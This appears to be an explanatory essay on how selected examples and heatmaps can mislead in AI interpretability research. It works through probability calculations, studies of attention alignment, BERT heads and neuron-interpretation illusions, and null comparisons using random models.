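If the author fixes three sentences in advance, the highlighter gets all three right with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the author instead runs it on 50 sentences and prints the three best heatmaps, all three will be perfect whenever the highlighter has had at least three hits. The probability of that is 1 minus the probabilities of zero, one and two hits:

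1 − 0.9⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ − 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.89

So an explanation with no content at all will supply three perfect figures about nine times out of ten.

A method that marks the right word 90% of the time has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 of marking it in all of three sentences fixed in advance. The random highlighter's probability is 0.001, so three hits favour the good method by 729 to 1. Three hits picked from 50 sentences look just as perfect in print, but they are much weaker evidence. The good method is practically certain to have at least three hits among the 50, and the random highlighter has them with a probability of 0.89, so the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.

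If a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the method is the good one, three hits on sentences fixed in advance raise this to about 99%, while three hits picked from 50 sentences raise it only to 11%.

| Sentences the author looked through | Random highlighter has three hits | Good method has three hits | Evidence for the good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, fixed in advance | 0.001 | 0.729 | 729 to 1 |
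| 5 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 116 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.070 | almost 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.323 | almost 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.888 | almost 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

Selecting examples quickly weakens the evidence, whatever the author's motives. An author who honestly looks for a clear example among 50 sentences weakens it as much as one who sets out to deceive. The loss depends on how many heatmaps the author could have printed, which readers seldom know.

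Suppose the author looks at one sentence after another and stops at the third hit. This takes an average of 3.3 sentences with the good method and 30 with the random highlighter. Readers could distinguish the two quite well from the number of rejected heatmaps, but the author discards those heatmaps without reporting how many there were. Looking at 30 heatmaps may take only a few minutes, so the author might not think of it as a search.

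Selected examples can keep much of their value as evidence if the paper discloses how many they were chosen from. Rocktäschel and colleagues drew ten pairs, printed heatmaps for seven, and describe six of those as showing attention working well. If a highlighter had a one-in-ten chance of success on each pair, the probability of at least six successes in ten would be about 0.00015. Real heatmaps don't have such a clear-cut chance of success, but a reader who knows how many pairs were drawn can at least make the estimate.

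The example overstates the evidence that real heatmaps provide, because most sentences contain several words that a reader would accept as right. If three of the ten words are acceptable, the random highlighter picks one of them 30% of the time, and even correct highlights on three sentences fixed in advance favour the good method by only 27 to 1.

The "right" word is also only the one readers expect, so highlighting it shows only that a heatmap is plausible. A program that marks any word on a list of emotional words might score 90% without using the model at all. Three hits on fixed sentences would rule out chance, but not this program. Ruling it out requires a comparison with a model or scoring rule known to lack the claimed pattern.

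### Searching through heads

Fixing the sentences in advance is not enough if the author can still choose the head. Suppose all 144 heads of BERT-base were random highlighters. Each would fit three fixed sentences with a probability of 0.001, and the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.13

An author would find a "sentiment head" in about one in eight such models, even though none of the heads is related to sentiment. The author would almost certainly find one in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 16,128 heads. Using five fixed sentences would reduce that probability to about 0.15.

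Choosing among heads can also distort a result based on many sentences. If each of the 144 heads had a 10% chance of marking the right word in a sentence, each would mark it in about 5 of 50 sentences on average. But there is a 74% chance that the best head would mark it in at least 11, a hit rate of 22% or more. To get an unbiased estimate, the author would have to test the chosen head again on new sentences.

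These calculations assume that a head's behavior in one sentence is independent of its behavior in the next, and that heads behave independently of one another. Neither assumption is true of real heads, and the two kinds of correlation have different effects.

Correlation between heads can leave the author with fewer independent chances to find a match. If the 144 heads formed 12 groups of identical heads, the author would have only 12 chances, and the probability of finding at least one match would fall from 0.13 to 0.012. As long as each head has a 0.001 chance of fitting the three sentences, no correlation between heads can raise that probability above 144 × 0.001 = 0.144.

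Correlation between sentences is a bigger problem. Suppose that each head always marks the same position, and that the right word comes last in all three sentences, as in "The film was awful". A head that marks the last word will fit all three. If the heads' positions are random, each head now has a 0.1 chance of fitting all three sentences, instead of 0.001, and at least one of the 144 almost certainly will. That head would seem to detect sentiment, although it only marks the last word.

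For a single highlighter, this kind of correlation makes selection matter less but also weakens the evidence from fixed sentences. Suppose the right word is in the same position in all 50 sentences. A highlighter that picks one position at random and marks it in every sentence gets either all of them right or none. It has a 0.1 chance of producing three perfect figures, whether or not the author selects them. Three fixed sentences therefore provide no more evidence than one, and if the good method also gets either all or none right, they favour it by only 9 to 1. Examples provide more evidence when they differ in length, structure and vocabulary.

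### Whether an outsider can detect the selection

The calculation assumes that readers know how large the search was, but an author may not tell them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an auditor could find out. It covers counterfactual explanations of models for tabular data, not heatmaps. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, for example a higher income that would have got an applicant a loan.

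They begin with a formal definition. For an input x, the admissible explanations are all those that the models and methods under consideration can produce:

E(x) = { A_f(x) : f in F, A in 𝒜 }

An explanation is cherry-picked if its provider withheld a better one, judged by their own criterion. Formally, F is the set of models, 𝒜 is the set of explanation methods, and A_f(x) is the explanation that method A gives for model f on input x. Each random seed counts as a separate model or method. A utility function, such as "the fewer changes, the better", ranks the explanations, with a fixed rule for ties, and an explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1.

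In one example, a bank rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would have received the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man, or if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. The first explanation involves two changes and the second involves three, so a bank that prefers explanations with fewer changes but sends her the second, which leaves out gender, is cherry-picking.

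The bank can justify giving the explanation without gender through what Hinns and colleagues call omittance. After looking at the explanations, it can claim that it prefers the one with the smallest total distance, with all features rescaled to a common range. The explanation without gender has a slightly smaller distance, at 1.025 against 1.044. Distance is a reasonable criterion, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that the bank chose it afterwards.

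How much an auditor can check depends on the level of access:

- With full procedural access, the auditor has the stated models, methods, criterion, code and seeds, and can rerun everything.
- With partial procedural access, something is missing, such as the seeds or the model.
- With explanation-only access, the auditor sees nothing but the explanations.

An auditor with full access can sometimes detect selective explanations. Hinns and colleagues used Adult, a standard dataset of census records, to simulate a provider who avoids explanations that mention sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could see within ten cases that better explanations existed. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found no evidence of this in ten cases, but found it in eight of the first 100.

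For partial access, they varied the seed of the model 50 times and the seed of the explanation method 50 times, each with and without the restriction on sensitive features. For each of the 200 runs, they averaged the number of changes over the same 500 test instances. In 25 of the 100 pairs with matching seeds, the restricted run needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one, even though it had fewer features to work with. This can happen because the method stops at the first explanation that works, so a restriction can keep it from making pointless changes.

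In the other 75 pairs the restricted run did no better than its partner, so the average number of changes carries some information. An auditor who could compare many runs of both types might well notice a difference. But an auditor usually sees one reported run, and ordinary variation between seeds can hide the restriction's effect. Switching between variants of the explanation method made a larger difference than switching seeds.

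Hinns and colleagues prove that someone who sees only the explanations can't detect cherry-picking if the provider may use any model and any explanation method, because some combination of the two could produce any explanation. Detection can be possible if the provider claims to use a simple model. A linear model, for example, can't treat a high income as an advantage for women and a disadvantage for men, so explanations that imply this can't have come from one.

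### What carries over to heatmaps

The exception for simple models applies to some heatmaps too. If an author claims to show the word weights of a linear classifier, "Chicago" must have the same weight in every review, and a reader can check that. Readers can't check heatmaps of large language models this way, because the same word can play a different role in every sentence.

The definition by Hinns and colleagues needs further adjustment because it covers the choice between explanations of one input, whereas people who make heatmap figures usually choose between inputs as well. Ranking the heatmaps of all the inputs together would easily fix this. The harder problem is that heatmaps rarely come with a stated criterion, and when they do, it may be clarity. Karpathy and colleagues, for example, said they were showing interpretable cells. Under the definition, printing the most interpretable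 cell would not be cherry-picking, because it ranks first by the stated criterion.

A figure chosen for clarity is poor evidence of how the model usually behaves, even when the author discloses the choice. The formal definition covers only the breaking of a stated rule. In the 50-sentence example, the rule itself weakens the evidence, and would weaken it just as much if the author had followed it exactly. Readers need to know the selection rule, and they need one that doesn't depend on how good the heatmap looks.

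The numerical results don't apply to heatmaps. The 25 pairs out of 100 come from one dataset, one type of model and one way of generating counterfactuals. A reader can confirm a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model, but there is no comparably simple test for a heatmap. Once the model and input are fixed, an attention heatmap doesn't depend on a random seed, so an author who wants a better one has to search through heads, layers or sentences.

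Omittance applies to heatmaps almost unchanged. If the author publishes the code, anyone can rerun it and get the same three heatmaps, which proves that the figures are real. But they can't tell whether the author looked at 47 others, or tried five methods before choosing this one. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance, for instance by declaring seeds, rather than trying to detect selection afterwards. The case for this is at least as strong for heatmaps, since a reader of a published figure typically has close to explanation-only access.

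## Patterns in selected examples that were checked on more data

An example picked because it looks good may still show a pattern that is typical of the model. The only way to find out is to measure the pattern on inputs that weren't picked that way. Researchers have done this for translation grids, attention heads that seem to follow grammar, and neurons that seem to represent a concept.

### Attention as word alignment in translation

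The grids that Bahdanau and colleagues printed in 2014 suggested that a translation model puts most of its attention on the matching word in the original sentence. Translation researchers already had programs that compute the links between matching words, called alignments, so they could compare attention with the programs' output on as many sentences as they liked.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with word alignments for six ready-made translation systems. They ran fast-align, a standard alignment program, on each system's input and output. For each output word, they checked whether the input word with the most attention was one that fast-align had matched to it, and added up how much of the attention went to the matched words.

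| Translation direction | Most-attended word matches fast-align | Share of attention on fast-align's words |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |

For five of the six systems, the grids had given roughly the right impression. A flawless grid would still be unusual. If each word independently had a 77% chance of a match, only about 7% of ten-word sentences would match on every word.

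The German-to-English system was very different. In the grid that Koehn and Knowles print for it, the attention seems to be one position away from the correct word throughout the sentence. The system still translated well, and they knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. They had also seen mismatches this large with other training data. A grid shifted by one position still has a neat diagonal, so a reader who doesn't know German could easily mistake it for a good alignment.

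Alignment programs make mistakes too, so fast-align may have caused some of the mismatches. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, instead used 508 German–English sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. They trained two German-to-English systems with different attention designs. For each English word, they took the German word with the most attention as the system's match.

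The simpler design had an alignment error rate of 0.60, where 0 is perfect. The other design, which also uses the result of the previous attention step, had a rate of 0.37 and translated better. GIZA++, a traditional alignment program, had a rate of 0.31. So attention can align words almost as well as a program built for the purpose, or much worse, depending on a detail of the design.

Ghader and Monz found that an average of 54% of the attention went to the aligned words, while Koehn and Knowles had measured 16.0% for the same translation direction. The two studies used different test sentences and reference alignments, but a gap this large suggests that the shift came from something about Koehn and Knowles's system and not from the German language.

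The average also hides large differences between types of word:

| Type of English word | Share of attention on the aligned German words |
|---|---|
| Numerals | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Adverbs | 50% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Pronouns | 45% |
| Particles, such as "off" and "up" | 36% |

The best-known grid from 2014 features "European Economic Area", two adjectives and a noun. If that model behaved like Ghader and Monz's, these are the types of words on which attention and alignment agree best. Choosing a verb to discuss would probably have produced a blurrier figure.

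Attention to words other than the aligned one isn't necessarily a fault. By Ghader and Monz's measure, attention for verbs was almost twice as far from the human alignments as attention for nouns, yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns. When it produced a verb, 16% of the attention outside the aligned words went to adverbs and negation, and 9% went to each of auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. All of these can help the system choose the right verb.

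Ghader and Monz conclude that attention captures useful information beyond alignment. This is plausible for verbs, although they relied on correlations and did not test whether removing the extra attention made translations worse. It is harder to see how the 14% that went to punctuation is useful. The evidence supports the claim that attention in these models usually favours the matching word, most reliably for nouns and numerals, but not the stronger claim that a grid of attention weights is an alignment.

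### Attention heads that seem to follow grammar

Clark and colleagues show attention maps of several heads in BERT, including the one that links objects to their verbs. In other maps, lines run from "the" to its noun or from a mention of a person or thing to an earlier one. The maps suggest that BERT has learned grammar, with particular heads handling parts of it.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, warns that visualisations of attention often use cherry-picked examples and "should not be interpreted as definitive evidence". But Clark and colleagues also tested their attention heads on *Wall Street Journal* articles in which linguists had marked how the words depend on one another. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction.

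The best of the 144 heads for each grammatical relation was compared with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. Without this comparison, a head that always attends to the next word could seem to detect the link between determiners and nouns, because "the" often comes right before its noun.

| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
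| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Particle and verb | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The attention head that links objects to verbs does as well on more data as its selected example suggests. It is right more than twice as often as the best fixed-distance rule, and the determiner head also does far better than the best such rule for determiners. For possessives, Clark and colleagues accepted the ending 's as a correct answer, although the linguists had marked a different word. That is sensible, but it can only have raised the head's reported accuracy of 80.5%.

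The last few rows show how a good-looking heatmap can mislead. A head that is right about particles 99.1% of the time would produce a correct heatmap for almost any sentence, but always guessing the same position is right 91.4% of the time. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head is practically no better than a fixed-position guess.

No single head predicts grammatical relations well overall. The best one is right for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Clark and colleagues note that their figure shows relations for which heads do particularly well, and they would not say that individual heads capture sentence structure as a whole.

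BERT's attention heads together contain a good deal of information about grammar, much more than any one head, so no heatmap of a single head can show it all. Clark and colleagues trained a small program to predict the grammatical links between words from the attention weights of all the heads, and it was right for 61% of words. When it also had information about the words' meanings, it was right for 77%. A similar program that had the meanings and the distances between words, but no attention weights, was right for 58%.

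They also tested whether a head could link a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one. The best head chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple system of four rules. That is a respectable result for a head that nobody trained for the task.

Picking the best of 144 heads slightly inflates these accuracies, as it would if the heads highlighted words at random. But luck could hardly produce a lead of 47 percentage points over a whole corpus. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, using a larger BERT with 384 heads and a different collection of parsed sentences. They ignored the direction of each link, which makes the task slightly easier.

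Htut and colleagues' best head for objects and verbs was right 86.4% of the time in a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, 77.4% in a version that keeps them, and 69.3% in RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture. The fixed-distance rule was right 40.5% of the time. For adjectives, the heads were again only slightly better than the rule. When the researchers built complete sentence structures from the weights of single heads, the results were not much better than linking neighbouring words.

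These tests show what BERT has learned, not whether it uses a particular head to produce a particular output. Clark and colleagues would count a head that tracks grammar as a discovery even if the model didn't always use it. They also mention studies that removed many heads without much harm, so there may be little to explain about some heads.

### Neurons interpreted from their strongest examples

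A neuron in a text model is a unit whose activation is a single number, like the memory cells whose activations Karpathy and colleagues showed by colouring text in 2015. Researchers often interpret a neuron by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the passages where the activation is highest. If these passages share a feature, the neuron may detect it, but the passages alone don't establish this.

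This procedure selects examples by design. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the top ten sentences for each neuron. One of their datasets had 164,246 sentences, so ten were about 0.006% of it.

They used the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a marker at the start of the text, which researchers often treat as a summary of the sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 included three that asked about the meaning of a song. The neuron seemed related to song titles.

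The same neuron's top sentences followed different patterns in other text. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a battle or a record contract. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one dataset could have published a clear and convincing interpretation.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. A set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 neurons), or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

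| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons looked very meaningful compared with random sentences, but random directions looked just as meaningful, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a particular neuron is special. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several explanation methods can produce plausible results even for networks with random settings. The patterns also depended on the dataset. Annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

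#### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each dataset contains only a narrow range of English. Quora questions, encyclopedia articles and novels have such different vectors in BERT that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. The top sentences from each dataset therefore come from different regions of BERT's vector space.

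Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences farthest along any direction in BERT's space may therefore be neighbours with a common theme, even if the direction has nothing to do with that theme, and the top ten from another dataset may share a different theme. Similarly, a country's ten northernmost houses would probably all be close together and have a lot in common, but they might be in a fishing village in one country and a ski resort in another.

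To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for neurons with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 against 0.010, a statistically significant difference). But both values are very low on a scale that goes up to 1, so the result supports the explanation without showing how much of the illusion it accounts for.

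The remaining cause is the annotators. One of them found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets, sometimes several in the same set. The researchers suspect that the annotators imagined some of the patterns.

The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest, and even when they left out the farthest 10%. They did this to check whether a few odd sentences might be responsible. The farthest 1% had taken 48% of all the places in the top tens, and many of them had nested quotation marks, like the questions about songs.

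#### What remained after the wider check

Some neurons did have a stable relationship to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. In single datasets, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with the 1.7% expected if the order were random.

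Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce, since four independent random orders would all pass about once in 13 million cases. The words involved most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are". The neurons therefore had real and general structure, but it was much less striking than a detector for song titles, and a reader of the top ten sentences would probably have missed it.

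Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. Their evidence comes from one model, mainly its last layer, and they checked two earlier layers only informally. This evidence doesn't show that every interpretation based on top examples is an illusion.

### Single neurons in newer language models

Research published in 2026 gives a much more favourable picture of neurons. It mostly concerns the hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks, while Bolukbasi and colleagues studied entries in a layer's output vector. Because these are different kinds of neuron, the newer results don't directly contradict theirs.

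The hidden units also had a poor reputation, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to split a network's activity into more understandable pieces. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the original neurons are as sparse a basis as those pieces. Researchers can therefore describe a computation with comparably few units without using a sparse autoencoder.

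*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata reports that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

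These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to ignore it. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who reads only the strongest examples would call it a *Titanic* neuron, but might call it a neuron for sea travel and old technology after including the weak ones. Cammarata regards these weaker responses as natural extensions of the main job and warns against taking any single score too seriously.

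The essay also describes a showcased example that made networks look more confusing than they were. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It became a standard illustration of the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space, and it helped convince much of the field that neurons were not worth studying directly. Cammarata now considers that interpretation of the circuit a mistake, and writes that it was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw".

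A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested interpretations of neurons in several ways. It studied a different Qwen model and grouped each neuron's activations by the role they played in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several important roles.

They found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its observed range. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. This is a good reason to look first at examples with strong activations, because the weak activations they leave out often have little effect on the model's predictions.

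Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its behaviour. Using the descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random passages are unlikely to resemble the ones that activate a neuron, so even a vague description might be enough. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised a few passages that happened to be similar would be unlikely to produce such text.

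In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description based on the neuron's activations doesn't mention the name.

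This is another reason top examples can mislead. Shone and Dunlap list the changing interpretations found by Bolukbasi and colleagues among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Looking at the output can reveal a common role that the input text hides, but their 1% figure is about unrelated concepts in a single contribution, not about whether the same theme appears in the top sentences of every dataset.

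*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, selecting them partly by reading their top passages. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. First impressions of a neuron therefore carried over to new text reasonably well.

In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the Goodfire results were based on, and suggested trying nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and tasks where the model has to learn a new pattern from the prompt. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary text might do something else on these inputs, just as neuron 221's apparent meaning changed between Quora and Wikipedia.

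Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extends the check to 23 open models. It measures how many neurons each model needs per token if the prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim that only some neurons matter at a time. But the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if nearly all of them have one clear function, a figure that shows a few neurons would leave out most of what the model needs to predict a single token. The same group is preparing a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

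## Comparing a heatmap with one from a model that has nothing to explain

A heatmap pattern that holds on thousands of new inputs may still come from the text, the design of the network or the scoring method rather than from what the model learned. Researchers can check for this with a null comparison, which repeats the analysis on a model, a set of labels or a scoring rule known to lack the claimed pattern. If the results look much the same, the original heatmap is no evidence for the claim.

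Suppose "waste" is dark in the heatmap of a film review, and the author claims the model has learned to pick out loaded words. The author could replace all the numbers the model learned in training with random ones and draw the heatmap again. The random model hasn't been trained, so it can't have learned which words are loaded. If "waste" is as dark as before, perhaps because the method tends to make rare words darker, the first heatmap doesn't support the claim.

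### Which claim each comparison tests

| Null comparison | What it takes away | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings throughout | Everything the model learned | The pattern comes from training |
| Random settings, trained word vectors kept | Everything learned beyond the word vectors | The later layers produce the pattern |
| Shuffled training labels | The link between texts and correct answers | The heatmap shows how the model gets from texts to answers |
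| Random scores | Any link between the scores and the model | The method finds important words better than chance |
| Partly trained model | The later part of training | The pattern explains an ability that the model gained late |

To shuffle the labels, researchers randomly reassign the correct answers in the training data and train a new model. A large network can memorise the shuffled answers, but it can't learn a rule from them that works on new texts. Some developers also publish copies of their models saved partway through training. If an attention head's pattern already closely matches the grammar in a copy that can't yet do the task, that pattern alone doesn't explain how the finished model does it.

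Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a null comparison when they compared BERT's neurons with random directions to test the claim that single neurons are special. None of these comparisons tests the output claim, that a particular word mattered for a particular output, because a random network also produces outputs, and some words matter for them.

### Image heatmaps from random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to image classifiers, whose heatmaps colour pixels. They randomised the weights of trained networks layer by layer, from the output down to the input, and compared the heatmaps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks predicted more than 95% of those labels.

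Plain-gradient heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative values while it passes gradients back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap however many layers were randomised. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Heatmaps of edges are convincing because most people would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

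The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. After several blocks of layers were randomised, the bird was still recognisable in the heatmap, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An author who plots absolute values could therefore print nearly the same figure for a trained network and a partly randomised one.

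Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black background pixel therefore scores zero, and the shape of a white digit shows up whatever the gradients are.

### Text classifiers with random parts

Text behaves differently, according to Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They trained BERT to classify film-review sentences and then randomised its layers from the top down. Once the topmost layer was random, the integrated gradients scores barely resembled the original ones. They attribute this to summing each word's scores, which lets positive and negative contributions cancel and preserves little of the input's own structure. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes mainly from one sentence,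 with a check on ten.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) reached a less comforting result with far more data. They made three classifiers for each of the 16 combinations of four datasets and four pretrained transformers. Two were trained the same way from different random starting points and gave the same answer for the vast majority of inputs. The third was "untrained", with random settings in the layers that turn the transformer's output into a verdict.

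They then took the highest-scoring quarter of the words in each heatmap and measured the overlap by dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. Two quarters chosen at random would overlap by about 14%.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | A trained and an untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
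| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For plain gradients, training the final layers did not change the overlap, so someone comparing two gradient heatmaps of a review could not tell from their similarity whether both classifiers had learned the task. Only SHAP clearly separated the untrained classifier from the trained ones.

Zafar and colleagues left the pretrained transformer beneath the untrained classifier intact. The transformer had already learned a great deal about English, perhaps including which words carry the most information. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that a gradient heatmap shows what the classifier learned about sentiment, but it doesn't show that training has no effect on the heatmap.

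Much of the disagreement between the two text studies may come from how they handled the sign of the scores. For the gradient methods, Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm, which drops the sign, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept it. Randomizing a model's final layers can easily reverse which words count for and against a verdict without changing which words have large scores.

Zafar and colleagues also removed words in order of their scores until the classifier changed its answer, much as Serrano and Smith had done with attention. On the trained BERT for film-review sentences, this took 22% of the words with SHAP scores and 61% with random scores. But all the methods also beat random scores on the untrained classifier, where SHAP scores required little more than half as many removals as random ones.

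Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure. It may not be one, since even an arbitrary classifier uses some words more than others, and a faithful method ought to find them. But the result does mean that a good removal score is not evidence that the model has learned something sensible. Kokhlikyan and colleagues saw something similar with shuffled labels. The heatmaps changed, but two common measures of their quality hardly did.

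### Features of random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran null comparisons on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into pieces called features. As in the neuron studies, a language model described each feature and the researchers tested the descriptions. In the version of the test they used, they gave the language model a separate prompt containing passages with some tokens marked and asked which markings fit the description.

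Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, one with all its parameters redrawn at random, and one with all but its trained token vectors redrawn. As a further control, they fed the trained model new random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

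At larger model sizes, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained models was wider at the smallest sizes. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found anything the language model learned.

The features themselves did differ in how many different tokens activated them, which Heap and colleagues measured. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A feature that is active on the word "the" is easy to describe correctly, and a random network can have such a feature because it still gives each word its own consistent vector. The scores alone don't show this difference, which is probably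 the most important one.

### The dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests.

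To reproduce this in a language model, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. They averaged each sentence's token vectors in every layer and tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with the reviewer's sentiment. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors, also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

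The correlations are the easy case. Testing 144 attention heads at the 0.05 level would produce about seven "significant" heads even if none were related to sentiment. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each head would need a p-value below 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035. Méloux and colleagues don't expect the random BERT's correlations to survive such a correction. They left the correction out on purpose to imitate the salmon study.

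They distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed or the particular data, or the author ran many tests and didn't correct for it.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the model poorly. A heatmap with one colour per word, for example, can't show that "not" reverses "good".
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
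- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the author measures one thing and claims another, for instance by showing that a probe can read sentiment from a layer and concluding that the network computes sentiment there.

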